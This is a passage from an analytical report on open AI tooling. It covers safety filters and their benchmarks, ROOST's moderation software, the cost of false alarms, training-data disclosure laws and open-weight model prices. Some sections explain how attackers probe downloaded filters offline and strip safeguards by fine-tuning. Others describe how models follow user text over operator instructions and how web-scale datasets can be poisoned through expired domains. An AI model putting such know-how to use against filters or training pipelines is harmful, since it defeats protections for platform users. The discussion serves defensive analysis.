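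| Model | Simple requests: harmful caught / harmless flagged | Harder requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% | 44% / 0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion weights | 44% / 6% | 4% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% / 4% | 16% / 1% | 3% / 13% |
| BabelGuard, 7 billion weights | 99% / 6% | 97% / 19% | 49% / 0% |

This comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each text. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard had to use their built-in categories, which may not cover that rule. The comparison also favours BabelGuard, Zhao and colleagues' own model, which they trained on other examples from the same benchmark. Even with the rule supplied, gpt-oss-safeguard missed more than half of the harmful replies. A developer that checks only its chatbot's replies, and not users' prompts, would miss a lot of harmful content.

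On six older multilingual benchmarks, which mostly cover general harms, the fixed-list filters did better than gpt-oss-safeguard. PolyGuard and an NVIDIA filter, both trained for several languages, had average F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.76, against 0.71 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Each filter's team had created one of the benchmarks, which may have helped its score. OpenAI's closed moderation service scored 0.57, so a small developer does not necessarily get a worse filter by choosing an open one.

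*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) covers ten African languages. Its initial questions came from a project involving 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. AI models turned the questions into local policies and into conversations that followed or broke those policies. The team then translated everything with Google Translate and discarded poor translations. The table gives F1 scores.

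| Model | Everything in English | English policy, African-language conversation | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before safety training | 98.5% | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| PolyGuard | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |

A Kenyan startup choosing between the two gpt-oss-safeguard models would do better with the smaller one, and should probably keep its policy in English even if its users write in Swahili. A careful human translation of the policy might narrow the gap between the two languages. The general-purpose gpt-oss-20b did nearly as well as the version with safety training, so a developer already running a capable model may not need a separate guard model for every job.

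These results are less certain for some languages than for others. Native speakers checked samples of the translations in only four of the ten languages, with one speaker per language. The final test set has 435 conversations in Swahili but only 39 in Nyanja.

In Mistral's own comparison, Shieldstral matched gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on ordinary text benchmarks, at 84.9%. When Calvi and colleagues tested how well the models distinguished between closely related harms, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. Shieldstral may still suit a small developer better, because it runs on a single consumer graphics card and produces one token per decision.

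Ponak cautions that a model may score well on any such test because its built-in judgement happens to agree with the test policy, then fail when a developer's policy differs. The marketplace that allows members to advertise should therefore test the filter on its own unusual rules as well as on obvious fraud.

### What ROOST provides

A filter only labels content, so a platform also needs software to act on the labels and software that lets staff review difficult cases. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) publishes both. It launched in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding, and its founding partners include Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. Its president, Camille François, is the first author of the Columbia report. According to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, the partners agreed to use the tools and contribute code, which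 should help with maintenance.

ROOST has two main tools. Osprey, which Discord donated, applies rules to events such as new posts and lets staff investigate suspicious patterns. Coop, which ROOST acquired from Cove, sends flagged material to human reviewers and records their decisions. It can also send reports of child sexual abuse material directly to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects them.

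ROOST also distributes guard models and ready-made policies. In March 2026 OpenAI contributed policies on six risks to teenagers, including dangerous challenges and harmful ideas about body image. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explains that even experienced teams struggle to turn a general safety goal into precise rules, because this requires understanding both the subject and AI. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they do not include all of its internal policies. It also suggests that developers translate them, but Abdullahi and colleagues' results are a reason to test any translation before using it.

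The most detailed account from a user of Osprey comes from Bluesky, a social network with about 39 million users in September 2025. When its safety analysts found a pattern of abuse, they used to have to wait for an engineer to write a rule in the programming language Go. With Osprey, they can write rules themselves. One rule of about 20 lines labels an account as a spammer if it is new, comes from a high-risk country and uses a known T-shirt spam domain.

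Chang reports in *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* that Bluesky's team now writes 22 rules a month, up from 13. Osprey handles over 45 million events a day and triggers more than 100,000 enforcement actions. Bluesky estimates that it saves about $70,000 a year on data storage, a reduction of around 70%. Chang doesn't report how many of the enforcement actions were mistakes or whether users now see less abuse.

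Kyodo, a messaging platform, is closer to a small developer than Bluesky is. Its chief executive says in ROOST's *Coop 1.0* that Coop has "totally transformed" how the company protects people, especially children. ROOST adds that Coop helped Kyodo catch threats it had previously missed, but doesn't say how many. Another, unnamed adopter estimates that it cut the annual cost of its safety tools by about 95%, but it serves tens of millions of users.

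All of these reports come from ROOST, which has an interest in successful examples. They are reasonable evidence that platforms can use the tools and save money, but weak evidence that the tools reduce harm. In November 2026 ROOST began a study of how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material, and the results could help platforms choose between them.

Free software also takes work to install. Bluesky's engineers had to connect Osprey to the network's stream of posts and write the code that carries out its decisions. When Wikipedia's engineers tried CoPE-B, another free guard model, their existing software did not yet support it, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, where they track their work. A company without such engineers can pay someone else to run the tools, and Musubi offers a hosted version of Coop.

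### What the false alarms cost

Harmful messages are usually rare, which makes even an accurate filter expensive to use. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 messages a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- It correctly flags 950 messages and misses 50.
- It wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages.
- Of its 10,940 flags, 950 are right, or about 9%.

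A benchmark can hide this problem. On a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, the same filter would flag 950 of the harmful messages and 10 of the harmless ones, for an F1 score of 97%. On the platform's real messages, its F1 score would be 16%. The 27% false-alarm rate in Zhao and colleagues' test, by contrast, makes the filter look worse than it would be in use, because they wrote the harmless requests to resemble harmful ones, and most real messages are much easier to recognize as harmless.

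If the platform blocks everything the filter flags, it will block nearly 10,000 harmless messages a month. Paying people $30 an hour to check the flags would cost $5,470 a month if each check takes a minute.

A slower model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can check flagged messages before human reviewers see them. If it confirms 90% of the harmful messages and clears 90% of the false alarms, it would pass 855 harmful and 999 harmless messages to the reviewers, so 46% of the messages they review would be harmful.

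Checking only the flagged messages would take little computing. With a policy of 500 tokens, a message of 100 and 300 tokens of reasoning, each check uses 900 tokens. The flagged messages would take about 10 million tokens in total, while checking all the platform's messages would take 900 million. The price depends on how quickly the platform needs an answer. At $2 an hour, the price in the Olmo 3 example, the platform could rent a chip for an hour a day for $60 a month, or keep one running all month for $1,460.

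| Arrangement | Harmful messages found | Chip rental | Reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check every flag | 950 | $0 | $5,470 | $5,470 |
| Second model runs for an hour a day | 855 | $60 | $927 | $987 |
| Second model runs all the time | 855 | $1,460 | $927 | $2,387 |

*An invented example. The totals leave out the first filter and the engineers' time.*

The second check saves at least $3,000 a month, but the number of harmful messages missed rises from 50 to 145. That may be acceptable for spam, but the platform might prefer to pay people to read every flagged message about suicide. It would also need quick answers about those messages, and a chip running all month would be idle most of the time because this platform produces only one flag every four minutes.

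### Whether publishing a filter weakens it

An attacker who downloads a filter can test messages against it in private, as often as they like. The operator of a hidden filter can notice repeated attempts and close the attacker's account. Suppose each attempt to get past a filter has an independent 1% chance of success. Someone who loses their account after 20 attempts has an 18% chance of getting through, while someone who makes 500 attempts on their own computer has a 99% chance.

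People probe hidden filters too, as researchers did with Google's Perspective service. An attacker with 25 accounts could make the same 500 attempts against the hidden filter in the example. Secrecy therefore helps most when accounts are hard to replace and the operator watches for probing. But it also prevents outsiders from finding some of the faults they could report.

Policy-reading models make publication less risky, because a developer can use a public model and keep its policy private. An attacker can still practise on the model, but a message that passes under a guessed policy may fail under the real one. Platforms can likewise use Osprey's public code without publishing their own rules. OpenAI has also kept Safety Reasoner and some of its internal policies private. A developer that uses a popular filter with its standard settings gets less protection, because whatever defeats the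 filter on one platform will probably work on others.

ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* welcomes gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that nobody can ever withdraw, but this permanence also applies to the model's weaknesses. OpenAI tested whether the model would follow an operator's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. In one test, the smaller version succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the same model before safety training. OpenAI considers this less important because the model is not meant to chat with users. But users write many of the messages it judges, so developers should not rely on it alone.

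Without a published filter, a small developer may have no filter, or may have to pay for one it cannot inspect. A published filter will stop many careless or unskilled people even if a determined attacker can get past it. A large platform that can build and monitor a good private filter has more reason to keep it secret.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave out the safety filter. This also saves money, because filters need computing power to run. In some recent launches, OpenAI has spent up to 16% of its computing power on safety reasoning.

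## What disclosure of training data reveals, and what it costs

A guard model can stop a chatbot from repeating a false story about a local doctor, but it can't show where the chatbot learned the story. Finding the source requires looking at the training data, which few developers allow.

Developers can disclose their training data at different levels of detail. A public summary describes all of the data in a few pages, while a provenance record lists the source, licence and processing of each dataset. Developers can also release the data itself, which is the fullest disclosure.

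Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compared what lawmakers hope to achieve with what they make developers disclose. They found a "specification gap", in which laws meant to protect copyright and privacy require only descriptions of the data, although people who want to check their own case usually need some access to it. The table makes a similar comparison for five questions.

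| Question | Public summary | Provenance record for each dataset | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use my copyrighted work? | No answer, only whether it used any protected works | Sometimes, if the record names a collection with a public catalogue | Yes, by searching for a passage |
| Is there information about me? | No answer, only whether there is any personal data | Rarely, though it may show where personal data came from | Usually, by searching for a name |
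| Did test questions leak into the data? | No answer | Only if the record names the test or a site that hosts it | Yes for exact copies, but reworded questions are harder to find |
| Is the data biased? | Rough signs, such as the main languages | Better signs, such as who collected and labelled each dataset | Researchers can count what is there and retrain a model without some of it |
| Does it contain dangerous material? | At most, what the developer says it removed | Which collections might contain it, and how the developer filtered them | Yes, by searching, but people who want the material can search too |

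Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a model was trained on one of her books. A summary of the training data might tell her that the developer used books, some of them under copyright. A provenance record might name the collection they came from. With the full data, she could search for her book's opening sentence, though finding it would not settle whether the developer had broken the law.

Readers have to take summaries and provenance records largely on trust. Shen and colleagues explain that testing the finished model rarely exposes a false summary or record, because a model can learn from a book without being able to recite it, and the same passage may have reached it from several places. Some facts, such as whether people consented to the use of their data, leave no trace in the model. Even when a developer publishes the training data itself, outsiders can test whether the model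 trained on that data, but they can hardly show that the developer left something out unless they already know what to look for.

A lawsuit may not produce a reliable list of training data either. In a copyright case against it, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used for training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found this "rather fanciful".

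Shen and colleagues also describe a service that reports whether a particular document is in the data, an option between a provenance record and full release. The novelist could check for her work without the books being released to everyone else. She would have to trust the answer, though, and the service would work less well for short or common passages.

### What people can do with the full data

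Ai2 publishes the training data for its Olmo models, including the recent Olmicro. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues provide separate datasets for each stage of training, along with the training logs and the programs that cleaned the data and removed duplicates.

Few people could find anything in trillions of tokens without help, so Ai2 also offers a search tool called OLMoTrace. *OLMoTrace* (2025) introduces it as the first system to trace a model's answers to its full training data in real time. It highlights phrases in an answer that also occur, word for word, in the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) shows how it handles a short biography of the singer Celine Dion:

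1. The software splits the answer into tokens.
2. Starting from each new word, it finds the longest run of tokens that also appears somewhere in the training data.
3. It adjusts the ends of each match so that they don't cut a word in half.
4. It throws away any match that lies inside a longer one.

The remaining matches include "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The user can then open the documents that contain each phrase.

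OLMoTrace can do this quickly because it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. Because the index is sorted, software can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part left to search. Searching the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain the smaller Olmo 3 model this way takes only about 43 steps.

A match shows that the model was trained on text containing those words. It doesn't show that the matching document is correct, or that the model learned the fact from it, since many pages may contain the same phrase. *OLMoTrace* therefore presents the matches as places where a model "may have learned" a phrase.

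Exact matching also misses anything that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with renamed variables. Changing "total" to "sum" throughout a program leaves it working but breaks every match that contains the word. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. A programmer worried about copying someone's code would therefore need a different tool, which would also require the training data.

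Researchers have used Ai2's data to study behaviour that outsiders could otherwise only guess about. Models often state how confident they are in an answer, and *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) looks for the training examples behind those statements. The researchers could search both the pretraining and later fine-tuning data for the Olmo models, but only the fine-tuning data for a model built on Meta's Llama 3, because Meta has not published its pretraining data.

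Published data can help people investigate models whose data is secret. "Membership inference" methods use a model's behaviour to estimate whether it trained on a given text. Testing such a method requires a model whose training data is known, such as OLMo 2, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses. A method may score well just by recognising recent events if all the test texts the model did not train on are newer than those it did. If the methods become reliable, the novelist might one day use one on a closed model.

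### What others no longer have to do

A full release of training data can save later developers most of the work of building a dataset, whereas a short summary such as "publicly available internet sources" saves them almost none. *OLMo-Detect* lists the origins of OLMo 2's main training data, which show that Ai2 also reused existing datasets. The web pages came from DCLM, a public corpus from which a classifier had selected the best 10%. The code came from StarCoder's collection of permissively licensed programs, and the academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedia articles came from Ai2's own earlier corpus.

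Other teams reuse Ai2's work in turn. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), a study of creativity in "naive" models, started with the Olmo 3 base model and fine-tuned it on a published mixture of about 2.15 million examples. The researchers could then concentrate on studying creativity, using tasks such as inventing a tool for cleaning teeth. The confidence study also saved work by searching Ai2's pretraining data with an index that someone else had built.

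Provenance records mainly save legal work. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly used for fine-tuning. On the popular websites where developers find them, more than 70% had no stated licence, and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. The team reduced the share without a known licence to about 30% by tracing datasets back to their creators. The correct licence was often stricter than the one on the website, so a company that relied on the website could have broken a dataset's terms without knowing it.

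If checking one dataset takes two hours, auditing 1,800 takes 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Every company that consults the audit avoids repeating the part it needs. But provenance records go out of date. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 follow-up by the same group, examined 14,000 websites whose pages appear in public training datasets. Within about a year, websites had put 5% of the text in one widely used dataset completely off limits to AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was 28%.

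Developers can also reduce the legal work by using only text that anyone may reuse. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, old books and government documents. All of it was in the public domain or under an open licence. They used it to train two models with 7 billion weights each, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. They were relatively good at coding and academic knowledge and weaker at everyday common sense.

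This is good evidence that a developer can train a useful small model without unlicensed text, but weaker evidence about the largest models. Llama 2 dates from 2023. At about four characters per token, the whole Common Pile comes to some two trillion tokens before filtering, about a third of what Ai2 used to pretrain the smaller Olmo 3 model. Open licences can also be wrong, as when somebody uploads another person's article and labels it free to use. Kandpal and colleagues tried to avoid such sources, but nobody can check the history of every document.

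Most of Olmo 3's data, by contrast, came from ordinary web pages whose authors never chose an open licence. Publishing the data lets those authors find their work in it, but doesn't give Ai2 permission to use it.

### What the EU and California require

Two laws now require public summaries of training data. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which it calls a "common minimal baseline".

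According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, companies use the form to report the types and amounts of data and to list the sources by kind: public datasets, licensed data, web pages, data from users and text written by AI. They must also explain how they respected requests not to use copyrighted work and how they removed illegal content. They name the top 10% of web domains by amount of content collected. Smaller companies name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

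A national newspaper would probably be on such a list, but the list would not show which of its articles the company used. The novelist's own website would probably be among the other 90%. The form requires less information about licensed data, and it requires descriptions in ordinary prose instead of technical detail, partly to protect trade secrets.

The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a company has to publish its training-data summary by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

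California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the 12 topics a developer must cover. They include:

- who owns the datasets or where they came from;
- roughly how many items they contain, and of what kind;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they contain personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights;
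- how the developer cleaned them, and why;
- when the developer collected them and first used them;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which means data made by AI or other software.

AB 2013 applies to systems released since 2022, including free ones. It makes no general exception for small companies or open-weight models, and it covers people who build a system or substantially modify one. A two-person startup that fine-tunes a downloaded model and offers it to Californians may have to publish a summary of the training data.

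The law requires a "high-level summary" but doesn't define "high-level", as Crowell's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes. It also sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued California three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, takes its property by making it reveal trade secrets, and is too vague. California replies that the summaries give ordinary facts about a product, which help customers compare it with others.

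In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November, and one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November the court had not ruled, and the law remained in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes a lawyer on California's side who thinks xAI will probably lose. But if the court applied the strictest First Amendment test, nearly any law requiring companies to disclose information could be at risk.

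### What developers have published

OpenAI's summary for California groups the data for all its systems by broad source: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of OpenAI's data collection to about 2018. xAI's summary uses similarly broad groups. Neither summary would help the novelist much, since almost any large model trains on public material.

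In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) borrows the phrase "transparency theater" for disclosures like these. He also thinks more detail would not be enough, because a list of sources doesn't show why a company chose them. For example, large developers run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know how those crawlers select pages. Earlier research on crawlers suggests that the selection can favour older, well-linked websites in English. A summary might reveal that most of the data is in English, but not that this is partly due to the crawler. Ai2's release partly addresses this objection, since anyone can read the code that selected the documents.

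In Europe, the first difficulty is finding the summaries. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for them when enforcement began, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* describes the search as very difficult. The researchers found the pages from Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident, and OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists models whose summaries are missing, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and several of Google's Gemini models. Some of these summaries may exist, but they are of little use to authors if specialists can't find them.

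The best comparison of companies comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual survey led by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 questions, each worth one point. Twenty concern training data, such as how the company acquired it, how much there is and which languages it contains. The overall scores fell into three groups:

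| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. They scored poorly on both where the data came from and what it contained, as they had in 2023 and 2024. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, so outsiders cannot tell how much test questions in the training data raised the models' scores.

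The average for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. These figures exaggerate the decline, because the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies. Still, some companies stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before.

A company can publish a model's weights and still disclose little about its data. Among developers that publish weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but the much more popular DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the overall average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the Open Source AI Definition requires.

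The index also measures only how much a company discloses, not whether its claims are true or easy to find. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, yet AIAL could not find the European summary for one of IBM's newer models.

### Why developers disclose so little

The most obvious reason for companies to keep their training data secret is the risk of lawsuits. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books shows what a company may have to pay if authors can prove what it used. A company that publishes its data gives them that proof, while a more secretive competitor that used the same books may avoid paying. Orr thinks copyright cases have encouraged secrecy for this reason.

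From the public's point of view, this is a poor argument because it is strongest for companies that have broken the law, but it explains why voluntary disclosure is rare. A law that covers every company removes the disadvantage of disclosing alone, though each company still has reason to say as little as the law allows. Companies could also reduce the risk by training on openly licensed text.

xAI's case is mainly about trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. This is plausible when a company discloses its exact data mixture. If it spent months discovering that a particular mixture of code and textbooks improves reasoning, a competitor could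 copy that mixture in days.

The trade-secret claim is much less plausible for a statement that a company used public internet data. California contends that xAI has not identified a specific secret that the law would make it publish. The summary xAI has already posted does not appear to contain one either. But California's defence of vague summaries creates a problem for the state too. Its main reason for requiring summaries is to help customers compare products, and a summary that reveals less to competitors is likely to help customers less.

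In a court brief supporting California's law, described in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of researchers and organisations warn that secret training data can hide personal information, leaked test questions and illegal material. They are right about the danger, but a summary that covers all 12 topics would reveal only the presence of personal information, and only in general terms. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) makes the more modest argument that large companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work, and that disclosure laws can weaken that control.

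Privacy is a better reason to withhold data than to withhold a description of it. Publishing a dataset full of old forum posts would spread people's names and addresses further, even if every post was already online. Ai2 reduced this problem by checking its PDFs, but could not remove it from billions of web pages. A search service can also leak information. If a dataset came from an HIV clinic, confirming that it contained a patient's record would reveal that the patient had attended. A company could still state that it used clinic records, where it got them and whether the patients agreed.

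Documentation also costs money, especially if a company has to reconstruct decisions that nobody wrote down. Orr notes that dataset documentation is often reconstructed this way, which turns a messy process into a tidy story. Keeping records from the beginning is cheaper and more accurate. Cost cannot be the main obstacle for the largest companies, since Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google but scored about twice as high as Google and the others in the middle group.

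It is unclear whether disclosure changes anything. Shen and colleagues compare it to nutrition labels, which help only if the figures are accurate, somebody checks them, and people or manufacturers then behave differently. Few customers will read a 12-part summary before using a chatbot. Journalists, regulators and rival companies may read it for them, but they need more detail than most summaries contain.

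### Whether published data helps people misuse a model

Özcan and colleagues raise a different objection, that published data may make a model easier to retrain for harmful purposes. They write in *Beyond the Binary* that full openness "expands the attack surface", but give no experiment or incident as evidence. Whether they are right depends on what the attacker wants to do and what the data contains.

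Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards gains little from the original training data, because fine-tuning requires only the weights and a fairly small set of new examples. An attacker who wants to train a new model from scratch could use the data, but would also need millions of dollars' worth of computing, and could get most of the same web pages from Common Crawl. Publishing training data that consists of ordinary web text therefore probably adds little risk.

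The risk is greater when the developer has assembled data that would be hard to collect again. A set of working cyberattacks, for example, could help an attacker train a model or serve as instructions. Publishing a filter can also be risky. If a developer removes dangerous biology from its data to make a model safer, publishing the cleaned data reveals little, but someone with the filter could run it on the same public web archive and keep only the pages the developer removed. A cautious developer might publish the cleaned data and a description of the filter, but withhold the filter itself and the list of rejected pages.

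Publishing training data can help outsiders find harmful material in it, but it can also spread that material. Developers had already trained image generators on LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of captioned images, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that it contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. He could find them only because the collection was public. LAION, the German nonprofit that made it, withdrew the collection and, in 2024, published a cleaned version. But it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded, which still contained the links. If a company had used the same images privately, it would not have spread the links, but outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the problem.

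Published data can also help people corrupt future models. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined image collections that, like LAION-5B, consist of links. Some of the links led to websites whose domain names had expired. Anyone who bought those names could replace the images, and later users of the collection would download the replacements. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of one collection of 400 million. Ai2 avoids this attack by publishing the text itself, so everyone receives the same copy. Collections made of links can include a digital fingerprint of each file, which lets users detect and discard replacements, but they then also lose files that the owners have legitimately changed.

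Public summaries avoid most of these dangers. They contain no attack code, and nobody can retrain a model on them. The list of web domains in the EU's form is a small exception, because an attacker can learn from it which websites a company has used and may use again. It covers the domains that supplied the most content, and many of those belong to large organisations that are unlikely to let them expire and be bought by an attacker. But if anyone can edit a site, an attacker could plant text there without buying the domain.

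## Whether open weights lower the cost of building with AI

A company building an AI product seldom needs the training data. It needs a model that does the job at a price it can afford, and open weights save it the expense of training one. It still has to adapt the model to its own work, run it and prevent harmful use. Open weights affect these four costs differently:

| Cost | Closed model | Open weights |
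|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Customers repay it through the price | Users pay nothing, and the developer has to recover the cost some other way |
| Adapting it | The developer decides what customers may change, and charges for it | Lower, because users can fine-tune freely and build on other people's versions |
| Running it | Included in the price, with a profit for the developer | Users rent chips or pay a hosting company |
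| Making its use safe | The price covers some filters, monitoring and staff | Users do most of this themselves |

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, according to Fortune (2026). Building a base model costs far more than fine-tuning one, so starting from someone else's can save most of the expense of a new model.

### The price gap and the $24.8 billion estimate

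*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) is the most detailed study of prices. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models and handles roughly 1% of the market. Between May and September 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23. The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on a test of graduate-level science. Yet closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue.

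Competition helps explain the low prices. Anyone with enough chips can run an open model. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

Nagle and Yue then estimated what customers could have saved by switching:

1. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat GPT-4.1 on science and coding at about a tenth of the price.
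2. Where they found one, they calculated the bill as if every user had switched to it.
3. Across several benchmarks and ways of choosing the replacement, the median saving was 70.6% of all spending on OpenRouter.
4. They applied that percentage to an estimated $35.1 billion market for 2025, which gave $24.8 billion.

The price gap is well supported. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) also used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence. The $24.8 billion estimate is much less certain. It assumes that OpenRouter's customers resemble everyone else's, that benchmarks measure everything buyers care about, and that switching costs nothing. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that some customers could also have saved by moving to a newer closed model.

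They also calculated that, without open models, the users of those models would have had to pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more for closed ones. In 2025, customers therefore saved at most about 5% of what they could have saved. Nagle, who also works at the Linux Foundation, co-wrote the Harvard study of open-source software discussed earlier.

### Cheap tokens and cheap tasks

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run, because some models use many more tokens than others to do the same work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026), a paper from Italy's central bank, compares the July 2026 cost of running several models through the same tests.

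| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of all the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 / $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 / $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 / $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 / $6.00 | $640 |

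Kimi K3's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but testing it cost only 29% less. It generated about 130 million tokens, twice as many as the median model, and was the slowest of the six. Grok 4.5, a closed model, was the cheapest to test.

The saving therefore depends a lot on which closed model a company would otherwise use. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* put the average cost of a test task at $0.68 for GLM-5.3, $0.84 for Grok 4.6 and $2.34 for Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.3 was 71% cheaper than Opus 5 but only 19% cheaper than Grok 4.6, and it scored slightly lower than both. A year earlier, *The Price of Progress* (2025) similarly found that open models gave the best results for a small or medium budget, while closed models made the fewest errors.

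A model's mistakes also cost money. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a study of AI in software security, recommends comparing the total cost of reaching the same quality. If a cheaper model saves $0.50 per task but someone paid $30 an hour spends an extra minute checking each answer, the checking costs $0.50 and cancels the saving.

### Who has switched

Use of open models rose sharply in 2026. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 but only 23% by July. Other companies' closed models make up part of the remaining 77%. The four companies' traffic still nearly tripled, because total traffic rose from 7.5 trillion to 58 trillion tokens a week. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites a similar jump at Vercel, which also routes requests between models.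 Vercel says open-weight models' share of its traffic grew from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August.

These figures probably exaggerate how far businesses in general have switched to open models, because routing services make it easy to change models and their figures count tokens instead of dollars. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), an economist at Ramp, which manages company expenses, called growth in business spending on open models "marginal but meaningful". PwC's chief AI engineer had not yet seen clients use them at scale.

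Some companies have given figures of their own:

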